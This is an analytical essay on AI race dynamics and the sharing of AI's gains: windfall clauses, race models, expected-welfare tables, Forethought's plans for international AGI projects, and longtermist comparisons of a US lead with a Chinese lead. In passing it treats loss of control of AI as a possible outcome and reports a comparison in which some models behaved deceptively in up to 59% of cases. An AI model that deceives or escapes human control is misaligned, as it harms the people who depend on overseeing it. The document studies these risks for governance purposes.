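The best-known mechanism for AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company signs a promise now to give away part of its future profits if they become extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. As an invented example, suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. If it made a $2 trillion profit in a year, it would owe 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion. Divided among the 800 million poorest people, that is $200 each, which would raise an income of $900 by more than a fifth.

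No company earns close to $1.2 trillion a year, so the promise costs almost nothing to make. It is the kind of insurance Bostrom and colleagues proposed, and it too gets harder to obtain as the likely winner becomes more obvious. It would also get harder to enforce. The clause binds a company, but that company's government could tax the windfall before it left the country, or take over the company. A state committed to national priority would have a strong motive to do both. The clause can therefore spread the gains only if the home government agrees to let them leave the country.

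Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" for all living people that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. Most other recent proposals would share the means of using AI instead of the profits. The United Nations in 2024 and Dennis and colleagues in 2025 proposed partnerships between countries to widen access to computing power and skilled people. The United Nations Development Programme wants open models that local developers can adapt to their own languages and needs. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI.

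Their supporters worry that the market won't reach everyone. Consumer AI products have spread quickly around the world, but about two billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, had no internet access in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. More than a billion lack essential goods and services. A ministry or a clinic can still use AI to help these people, which is why Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count indirect benefits. But companies have little reason to build products for people who can't pay, so a tool that diagnoses crop disease and works in a language poor farmers speak may never appear unless someone funds it.

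Technology can sometimes get around the failures of aid. When mobile phones reached poor countries, they improved incomes and access to information without a foreign ministry running a programme for each village. Phones spread partly because they were cheap and people needed little else to use them. AI may spread the same way, through the phones people already own, although an AI diagnosis is of limited use to a patient who can't get the drug.

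### How much larger a national strategy would have to make the total

None of this rules out national priority if a national strategy produces much larger total gains. A government might argue that its companies invest so heavily because they expect to win, and that a larger total at home is better than a smaller one shared widely. With logarithmic wellbeing, we can calculate how much larger the total would have to be.

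In the extreme case, one strategy creates a trillion dollars for the world's poorest, and the other creates a larger sum that stays with Americans. To match the 700 million units that the poorest would gain, each of the 340 million Americans would have to gain about 2.05 units, which means multiplying an income of $80,000 by 7.8. That takes about $541,000 each, or $184 trillion in total. The sum has to be 184 times as large, rather than 57 times, because each extra dollar adds less to Americans' wellbeing as they get richer. If the elasticity is above about 1.2, no sum is large enough, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing more money can give people who already have $80,000, and the limit for all Americans together is below what the poorest gain from the first trillion.

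In practice some of the gains from a national strategy would reach foreigners through trade, cheaper goods and published research. Let *a* be the share of the gains that reaches the poorest when countries share deliberately, and *b* the share that reaches them under a national strategy. An extra dollar is worth 89 times as much to someone on $900 as to someone on $80,000. For gains small enough to leave those incomes roughly unchanged, the national total must be larger by a factor of

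*k* = (1 + 88*a*) / (1 + 88*b*)

If countries shared AI's gains equally per person, the poorest tenth of people would get 10%. A national strategy that sent them nothing would have to produce 9.8 times as much in total to do as much good. It would need to produce 5.2 times as much if it sent them 1%, and 1.8 times as much if it sent them 5%. If it sent them 10%, any increase in the total would make it better than equal sharing. These figures understate the case for sharing because they treat everyone outside the poorest tenth as if they were already on $80,000, and most of them have much less.

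A national lead could multiply the total fivefold only if it became decisive. With Chinese companies only months behind, an American lead would barely change the total over several decades. A leader whose AI improved itself might add far more, but it would then also have the power to decide how much everyone else received.

That is a question about control, which the formula leaves out. It measures wellbeing only by income, so a dictator who paid every poor person $1,250 a year would score as well as a treaty that did the same. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately separate their claim from any right to a say in how a technology is governed, though they think people probably have that right too.

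Who controls the payments matters even to someone who cares only about income, because a hegemon can stop them. If there were a 10% chance each year that a new leader would end the scheme for good, the poorest could expect about ten annual payments. If a treaty that was harder to break cut the chance to 2%, they could expect about fifty. A treaty that paid $400 a year would therefore give them more over time than a hegemon who paid $1,250.

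## Formal models: control by one state compared with shared control

Income is too narrow a measure for deciding between a hegemon and a treaty, because the worst things transformative AI could do are not losses of income. A broader method is to list the ways the world might turn out, give each a value for humanity as a whole, and multiply that value by its probability under a given arrangement. The sum is the arrangement's expected global welfare:

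*E*(*W*) = *p*₁*W*₁ + *p*₂*W*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*W*ₙ

Most of the disagreement is about five possible outcomes. The great powers may fight a war. Humans may lose control of AI. One state or group may rule everyone for its own benefit (tyranny). Hostile powers may hold each other in check without fighting (stalemate). People everywhere may share the gains from AI in peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats war, loss of control and domination by one state as the three dangers of racing.

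The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Open race | Unipolar control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 5 | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Loss of control of AI | 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Tyranny | 20 | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| Stalemate | 50 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Peaceful sharing | 100 | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Expected welfare | | 42.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |

Control by one state ends the race, so the winner has time to test its systems, which in the example halves the chance of losing control of them. Stalemate nearly disappears, but tyranny becomes more likely, and so does war, because rivals may strike while they still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce the chance of such a preventive war, and warns that rivals might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. It recommends that Washington show restraint, which rivals might need to trust only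 until the strategic situation changes. Shared control makes tyranny and war less likely, but stalemate becomes more common because governments that must agree can block each other.

In the table, unipolar control would rank above shared control if its chance of tyranny were 21% instead of 30% and its chance of peaceful sharing rose by the same amount. It would also rank higher if shared control had a 17% chance of ending in loss of control instead of 10%, with peaceful sharing less likely by the same amount. Most of the dispute is therefore about how likely a dominant state is to abuse its power, and whether several governments can keep to common safety rules. A longtermist would value loss of control far below the other outcomes, because it could prevent every later generation from existing.

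### Why a state that counts only its citizens accepts too much risk

A government can agree with an impartial judge on every probability and still make a different choice, because it counts fewer people. Suppose a state has 4% of humanity, as the United States does, and racing would give each of its citizens a gain worth a tenth of a life but add a risk of killing everyone on Earth. If the government counts only its citizens, it weighs that gain against each citizen's added risk of death, and accepts any added risk below 10%.

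An impartial judge counts everybody who might die. If foreigners gain nothing, the average gain across humanity is 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.004 of a life, so the judge accepts only risks below 0.4%. If each foreigner gains half as much as a citizen, the average gain is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.052, and the limit rises to 5.2%. In general the break-even risk is

*r* = *g* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

where *g* is the gain per citizen, *s* is the state's share of humanity and *f* is a foreigner's gain as a fraction of a citizen's.

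At a risk of 3%, and with foreigners gaining nothing, the race looks worthwhile if only the state's own citizens count. Its 340 million citizens gain the equivalent of 34 million lives, against about 10 million expected deaths among them. But the race also causes about 237 million expected deaths abroad. Even a government that gave each foreigner a tenth of a citizen's weight would still accept a risk of up to 2.9%.

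Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses "hazard externality" for the AI case, in which each racer bears only part of the risk its speed adds.

Sharing the benefits narrows the gap. If foreigners gained as much as citizens, the government and the impartial judge would both accept a risk of up to 10%, so counting only citizens would happen to give the right answer. If each foreigner instead lost a hundredth of a life because of the race, the judge would reject it even at zero risk.

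The example assumes that the danger disappears if the state stays out. Advocates of racing reply that a rival will race anyway, so a government should count only the risk that its own participation adds. That added risk could be small, or even negative if the state is more careful than its rival, but it could be large if each side responds to the other by cutting precautions. Working out which is the case requires a model of how racers react to one another.

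### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016). In it, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team starts with a random capability, *c*, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
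3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in skill are usually larger than the lead it would get.

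The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

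*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of a half, and humanity's survival depends on a coin toss.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, every team knows every team's capability. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ = 2.

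| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

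Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make a race more dangerous. When every team's capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its margin over the second team allows, so a close race is very dangerous. Teams that don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, so they can't adjust their level of care to it.

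Moral views affect the model most directly through enmity. A government that counts only its own citizens' welfare, and expects them to get nothing from a foreign victory, has an enmity close to 1. Two impartial governments would each ask how much worse the whole world would be under the rival. If each thought its own victory would make a world worth 80 and the rival's a world worth 60, enmity would be 0.25. The risk in a two-team race with μ = 2 would then be about 13% when each team knows only its own capability and 12% when both capabilities are public. The governments could still disagree about who deserved to win, but neither would risk as much to stop the other from winning.

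### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a promise by the winner to share its gains. Consider two teams that don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1. If the winner keeps everything, each team takes half the possible precautions and expects a payoff of 0.25. If the winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize, each takes three quarters of the precautions and expects 0.375. Sharing would therefore benefit even selfish teams, provided that each believed the other would honour the promise.

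*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of steps in which unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions. In its basic version, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it, so the model omits the risk to everyone else, the externality that matters most to an impartialist.

Armstrong and colleagues also capped the harm from catastrophe. In their model, a team could not consider a rival's victory worse than catastrophe, or catastrophe more than one unit worse than its own success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, removes this cap. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe victory. Both states race when *C* is low and pause out of self-interest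 when it is high enough. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to overtake it.

In the earlier example, where a safe win is worth a tenth of a life to each citizen, a government that counts only citizens sets *C* at 10. An impartial judge sets it at 250 if foreigners gain nothing and at about 19 if they gain half as much as citizens. So the more foreigners a government counts, the more willing it should be to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues from self-interest against the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

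Recent models also reverse the result about information. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The further capability exceeds that level, the greater the risk. The firms only race if the risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and may do either in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that firms push a dangerous technology further when they learn about each other's progress more slowly.

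Both results can be true. In the 2016 model teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. When teams can react to each other, they can also use it to catch cheating. Washington and Beijing react to each other month by month, so the newer models fit them better, and those models support exchanging information about AI systems. Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies that a risk can be too low to restrain two firms and still be intolerable for everyone else. They observe that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

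Gan's model estimates how much coordination could matter, taking its main inputs from an invented scenario in which three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on each company's research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. Gan doesn't offer these results as forecasts.

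He separates two causes of the haste, the hazard externality and the prize for arriving first. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks, or 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%, though the split depends on which cause he removes first. For the argument about citizens and foreigners, this means that making a state bear all the danger it creates would not be enough to stop a race if winning still brought far more than coming second. Restraint by one lab also does much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six American companies to safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it would leave the race in the model as fast as before.

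Gan's common rule is best for the companies jointly, but it leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. An impartialist's answer could therefore be longer or shorter than 69 months.

### One decision-maker for the whole world

If races cause so much of the danger, one remedy is to remove the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the race model, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could ban a dangerous experiment everywhere, stop arms races and solve problems such as climate change, which separate states leave to each other.

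Control by one state would create a singleton (a single decision-maker at the highest level), but so would a world federation or a treaty body able to enforce its decisions against every member. The advantages of having one decision-maker therefore don't show that it should be a state. They count against an unregulated balance of power, which is only one form of shared control.

The objections apply to any singleton, though most strongly to a national one. Nobody outside can stop it from abusing its power. A small group inside can seize it, and has more reason to try because success would give them control of the whole world. If such a coup had a 1% chance of succeeding each year and nobody could reverse it, the chance of one succeeding within fifty years would be about 40%. A singleton's mistakes are also harder to find because they apply everywhere at once, whereas people can compare the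 results when several powers run different policies, and move away from the failures.

A singleton could also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes in *AGI and World Government* (2026) how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. As in the dominance doctrine, it would do this with AI that quickly improves itself. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. Forethought presents this as one of several possibilities, another being that competitors soon catch up.

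### Forethought's comparison of AGI projects

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a joint project led by democracies, including the United States, with three alternatives. It uses a more demanding definition of AGI than usual: AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

| Alternative | Advantages of a joint project of democracies | Disadvantages |
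|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | No country has sole control; more legitimate; formal benefit-sharing more likely; possibly a larger lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucracy, so it might fall behind; more people to keep secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
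| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve; gives away less to authoritarian states; harder for a Security Council veto to block | Weaker claim to speak for the world; China has less reason to join, so a race or a conflict with it is more likely |

He tentatively ranks the joint project as the best feasible option and models it on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what values to build into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Four smaller founders acting together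 could therefore block the United States, but one alone could not.

Votes would matter little if the United States could seize the project's computers. To prevent this, half the data centres would be abroad, the leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for every data centre, and the founders would hold separate pieces of the key to the encrypted models. The author suspects Washington might refuse the kill switches. The switches would also need to keep working against a government using AI to look for ways to disable them.

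The founding countries have about 760 million people, 9% of humanity, and would own 67% of the equity. Countries that stopped training frontier models would together get at least 10%, and China could join later. The author admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world. In the companion note on world government, Forethought argues that the injustice is less serious than it seems. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a fair point about the variety of moral views in government, but it does not show that the excluded 91% would be safe, since voters often care little about what their government does to people abroad.

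A coalition would not necessarily take fewer risks than a single state. In the example of a gain worth a tenth of a life, a coalition of any size that counted only its own members would accept the same 10% risk as a single state if each member received that gain. If the coalition instead divided the American gain among all 760 million members, the limit would fall to about 4.5%. That is still eleven times the impartial limit when outsiders get nothing, so the share that goes to non-members matters more than how many countries join.

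An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is more sceptical of concentration. Merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, but China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. A single project would also make a coup easier, because fewer independent experts could discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to himself. Competing companies have to sell access to their systems to survive, whereas a monopoly would share access only under a policy that a later government could change. The analysis concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but that this is very uncertain and that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

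The joint project tries to address these worries by giving other governments a share of control, but it is still a monopoly. The author has since become less sure that it is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will make companies solve the problem of controlling it. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue it.

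### Whether spreading power wastes value

Someone might accept all these dangers and still prefer a single decent ruler, fearing that many people with a little power each would use it for themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines this worry. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone.

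Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values private projects a thousand times as much as the same resources used for a shared good. Acting alone, they all fund private projects. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy's worth of private projects and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by each person's own standards. A single ruler with the same preferences has nobody to make that deal with, so he uses everything for private projects.

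Forethought also models a world of ten billion people with $100 trillion to spend in total, where people value their private projects five billion times as much as shared ones.

| Who decides | Basic needs of those in power | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly all of the $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
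| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The result depends on people's preferences, and Forethought is quite uncertain what these will be. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income however much good it does. If that continues, neither coordination nor the distribution of power changes how much goes to shared goods. If people instead run out of private wants as they get richer, a ruler may do more for others than a large population sharing power would, because it takes fewer resources to satisfy one person's wants than ten billion people's. In that case, shared goods get the least when power is widely spread and nobody can coordinate.

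Coordination is hard because everyone would like the others to pay. The paper finds no voluntary contract that reliably solves this, and describes government taxation as the best method available. It therefore matters how many people have a real say and whether some institution can bind them. A treaty among five dictators would allow trade among only five people, while a treaty among five democracies could include all their voters.

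Patriotism can limit the trade too. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values national benefits a hundred times as much as benefits that everyone in the world cares about. He would get more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with ten billion people worldwide. A world of well-run but separate nations might therefore fund national goods generously and neglect global ones. An armed balance of power between rival blocs would also divide control without giving anyone a way to raise money for global goods.

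## Long-run estimates: extinction risk against the values of the leading state

If humanity survives, most of the people affected by advanced AI will live long after it arrives. Longtermists therefore compare possible AI leaders by how likely humanity is to survive the arrival of advanced AI and how good the future would be under each leader. A state that races for the lead may improve the future it expects to shape, but lower the chance that humanity survives.

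### The case for putting survival first

The best-known argument for survival comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Assuming ten billion people for each of its ten trillion stars, Bostrom calculates that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

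Bostrom concluded that this is a reason to put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most 1% of the time available. Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction would waste, in expectation, 1% of everything humanity might achieve. A longtermist who accepts this won't support an all-out national effort just because it is promised to bring new medicines a decade sooner. The state would have to show that its lead made survival more likely or the surviving world better.

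Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also prevent every later generation, whereas most people think it is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, even if humans never leave it. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

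From this he derived a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also futures in which humanity develops mature technology and uses it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify. Someone who follows maxipok therefore has reason to care which state leads only if one state's future would be OK and the other's would be a catastrophe.

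Where to draw that line is a moral judgment. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this definition of existential risk depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. An American longtermist and a Chinese official could agree on every fact and still disagree about which country's victory would be a catastrophe.

### The case for the quality of the future

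The philosopher William MacAskill thinks longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving world would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Under these assumptions, making survival certain would raise its probability by 20 percentage points and add 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

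These figures compare complete solutions, which nobody has for either problem. MacAskill suspects that the quality of the future is harder to change than the chance of survival, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly equal priority. His estimate of 10% needs defending, because a peaceful world without poverty or disease sounds much better than that. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that near-best futures are a narrow target, which people could miss while living very well by present standards. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautioned that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be wonderful for the people in it.

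Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example in which maxipok recommends the worse option. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. The future's expected value is 95% of what it could be with the world government and 99% without it, yet maxipok still favours the world government because it makes survival certain. A state with unipolar control over AI might offer the world the same trade-off.

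Bostrom's rule would work well if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless. Forethought examines several reasons to expect this. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best one. People may also spend more on moral goods once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves. Perhaps value has a ceiling, and a hundred billion happy people living in peace would already come close to it. If any of these is right, it matters little whether the United States or China leads, provided that both are good enough to start with.

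Forethought finds none of the three convincing. An immortal dictator might refuse to learn what was good so that he wouldn't change his mind. Rich people with moral aims could spend their fortunes on temples to their god. The idea that value has a low ceiling is more intuitive, and Forethought concedes that it would go against common sense to trade a guaranteed world of happy, peaceful people for a tiny chance of something better. But an impartialist who doubts this idea can't use it to conclude that the choice of leader is unimportant.

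A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, offered a different defense of Bostrom. The commenter thought that most events with predictable, lasting bad effects would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. That may be true of a world tyranny, but it is harder to believe that having one flawed but bearable leading state rather than another would make so large a difference.

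### When racing pays

A longtermist can combine the two quantities by multiplying the chance of survival by the average value of the future under each leader, weighted by the chance that each leads:

*E* = (1 − *r*) × [*q* × *B* + (1 − *q*) × *R*]

Here *r* is the risk of extinction, *q* is the chance that the better power leads, and *B* and *R* are the values of the future under the better power and its rival.

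Suppose that *B* is 1 and *R* is 0.6. If the better power doesn't race, it has a 50% chance of leading, and the risk of extinction is 10%. The average value of a surviving future is 0.8, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Racing raises the better power's chance of leading to 80%, which raises the average value to 0.92. Racing therefore has the higher expected value if (1 − *r*) × 0.92 is more than 0.72, which holds until *r*, the extinction risk with racing, reaches about 22%. If *R* is 0.9 instead, that threshold falls to about 13%.

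In general, the break-even risk is

*r** = 1 − (1 − *r*₀) × *V*₀ / *V*₁

where *r*₀ is the risk without racing, and *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the average values of a surviving future without racing and with it. Only the ratio of the two averages matters. The answer would be the same if the better power's future were nearly perfect or only a tenth as good as the best, as long as the rival's were 60% as good.

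| Change to the example | Racing pays until the risk reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Rival's future is worth 0.9 | 13% |
| Rival's future is worth 0.3 | 32% |
| Rival's future is worth 0 | 44% |
| There is a 30% chance that the supposedly better power is really the worse one | 15% |
| Racing raises the better power's chance of leading only to 60% | 14% |
| Racing lowers the value of the better power's own future to 0.9 | 14% |

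The last change is plausible because racing could encourage secrecy and concentrate power. MacAskill makes the related point that a world needing to be saved from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated in other ways, so the future we save may be worse than we hoped.

In the original example, maxipok's answer depends on how we classify the rival's future. If a future worth 0.6 counts as OK, racing isn't worth any added risk, and the limit stays at 10%. If it counts as a catastrophe, racing is worth a risk of up to 44%, because only the better power's victory counts as success. The formula, which gives 22%, avoids this jump, but it requires a number for the value of the rival's future, and people can easily choose one that suits the side they already support.

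The comparison also assumes that the only alternative to racing is not racing and changing nothing else. A treaty that produced a future worth 0.9 with a 5% risk of extinction would have an expected value of 0.855, while racing would be worth 0.828 even if it added no risk.

### Whether the first leader's values would last

Most rulers' influence fades, so the first AI power would matter as much over millions of years as the example assumes only if its rule or its values became very hard to displace. Longtermists call this lock-in. Forethought thinks it could happen within our lifetimes, because AI could help a government keep power indefinitely. Lock-in could also come with the founding of a permanent world government, the first laws on the rights of AI minds, or the division of resources in space.

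How much extinction risk a race is worth depends on the chance of lock-in. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the first leader's values last, and that otherwise the future will be worth 1 whoever led first. If the rival leads, the expected value is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.9. A person who thinks a rival's world would be much worse but probably temporary should accept a risk of only 13%, the same as a person who thinks it would be slightly worse but permanent. Anyone who tolerates a high risk of extinction to stop a rival from leading has to believe both that the rival would be bad and that its rule would last.

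Racing might also make lock-in more likely, because a state that wins narrowly and fears a comeback has a reason to entrench itself. Forethought suggests that governments could reduce the danger by postponing irreversible decisions, for instance with treaties that lapse unless members renew them, or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. It also suggests that they try to improve whatever does become permanent, by making sure that no single country or company dominates the bodies that govern AI.

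That advice conflicts with the plan to help the best state win. MacAskill's goal is what he calls viatopia, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its big decisions thoughtfully. He thinks committing now to any particular ideal future would be a great mistake. A leading state could conceivably bring about viatopia and then hold back from deciding the rest of the future, but it would have to give up much of what it had raced for.

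### Three forum estimates

Writers on internet forums have tried to apply this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. None of the three estimates below was peer-reviewed, but their assumptions are easy to examine.

The 2025 essay that expected a future led by the Chinese Communist Party to bring fairly good lives but miss out on moral progress gave no probabilities. In the formula's terms, it rated that future as tolerable by present standards but worth much less than a liberal one. It also considered human survival less likely under a Chinese lead, partly because most research on AI escaping human control comes from the West. Since China is behind, it argued, any Chinese lead would also be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. A large American lead would leave time to be careful, though the essay left open whether Washington would use it.

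His method can give present wrongs almost no weight. He expected that the persecution of China's minorities, though deeply tragic, would not be a large part of the total value of a future with trillions of people. A total utilitarian has to accept this, but the same reasoning would excuse great cruelty by any state that promised a large enough future. He acknowledged that a CCP-led future looks considerably worse to someone who values democracy and human rights for their own sake. He also had little evidence about the future. He cited figures showing that Americans give 1.44% of national income to charity and Chinese people 0.03%, but put little weight on them because the two societies are so different.

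Another writer expected racing to be a mistake, built a simulation to check, and found the reverse. The simulation gives extinction a value of 0 and a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure a value of 1. An American victory is worth 0.95 on average and a Chinese one 0.8, or 0.85 if China isn't racing anyone. The table shows the average risk and the results.

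| Who builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.8 |
| China, unopposed | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 |

The estimate was 0.754 for racing and 0.722 for letting China go alone. Campaigning for the consortium did slightly worse than racing if the campaign had a 10% chance of success and better if it had a 20% chance, the only two values tested. By interpolation, the two strategies are equal at about 13%.

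The model understates the case for racing because it draws each country's date for transformative AI separately from a very wide range, so a country that is one year behind on average still wins almost half the time. The results imply that the United States wins only about 53% of races. If it won 80%, racing would be worth about 0.81, and the consortium would need a 35% chance of success to match it. The writer admitted that the timing was not quite right. But the model also assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe, and in a footnote the writer put the real chance at about 55%. If the risk of catastrophe from an American victory in a race were above about 16%, and the other inputs stayed the same, letting China go alone would beat racing.

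In June 2026, the third writer asked whether Beijing would stop a dangerous AI sooner than Washington would. After listening to an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, he realised that the Communist Party's determination to keep power might be an advantage. He reasoned that a regime that fears any rival at home should treat an uncontrollable AI like an invasion. He expected the party to place officials in companies and agencies to watch for such a system. In the American scenarios he had read, the government acted only after a whistleblower went to the press.

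His doubts about this argument are as useful as the argument. Chinese officials might hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, because nobody wants to be the one who slowed the national effort. A Chinese engineer who saw a problem could only report it to superiors and hope they listened. He also looked for evidence that censorship teaches Chinese models to deceive, and found none. In one comparison, a Chinese model behaved deceptively in 14.5% of cases and two OpenAI models in 47% and 59%. The OpenAI models were open models, not the company's best, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable American systems.

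He ended up more ambivalent about who should win. For his argument to reverse the usual ranking, the difference in safety would have to be large or the difference in values small. If a Chinese-led future without extinction is worth 0.6 times as much as an American-led one, an American lead is better whenever the American risk of extinction is below 40%, even if the Chinese risk is zero. If it is worth 0.9 times as much, a 5% risk under China and a 15% risk under the United States would make the two about equal.

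He also questioned whether racing changes who wins. Because Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation, he compared American companies to a tow-truck driver who speeds up to stay ahead of the car he is towing. If the United States already had a 90% chance of leading and racing raised it only to 95%, racing would be worthwhile only if the risk stayed below about 12%, barely above the starting 10%.

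### People alive now

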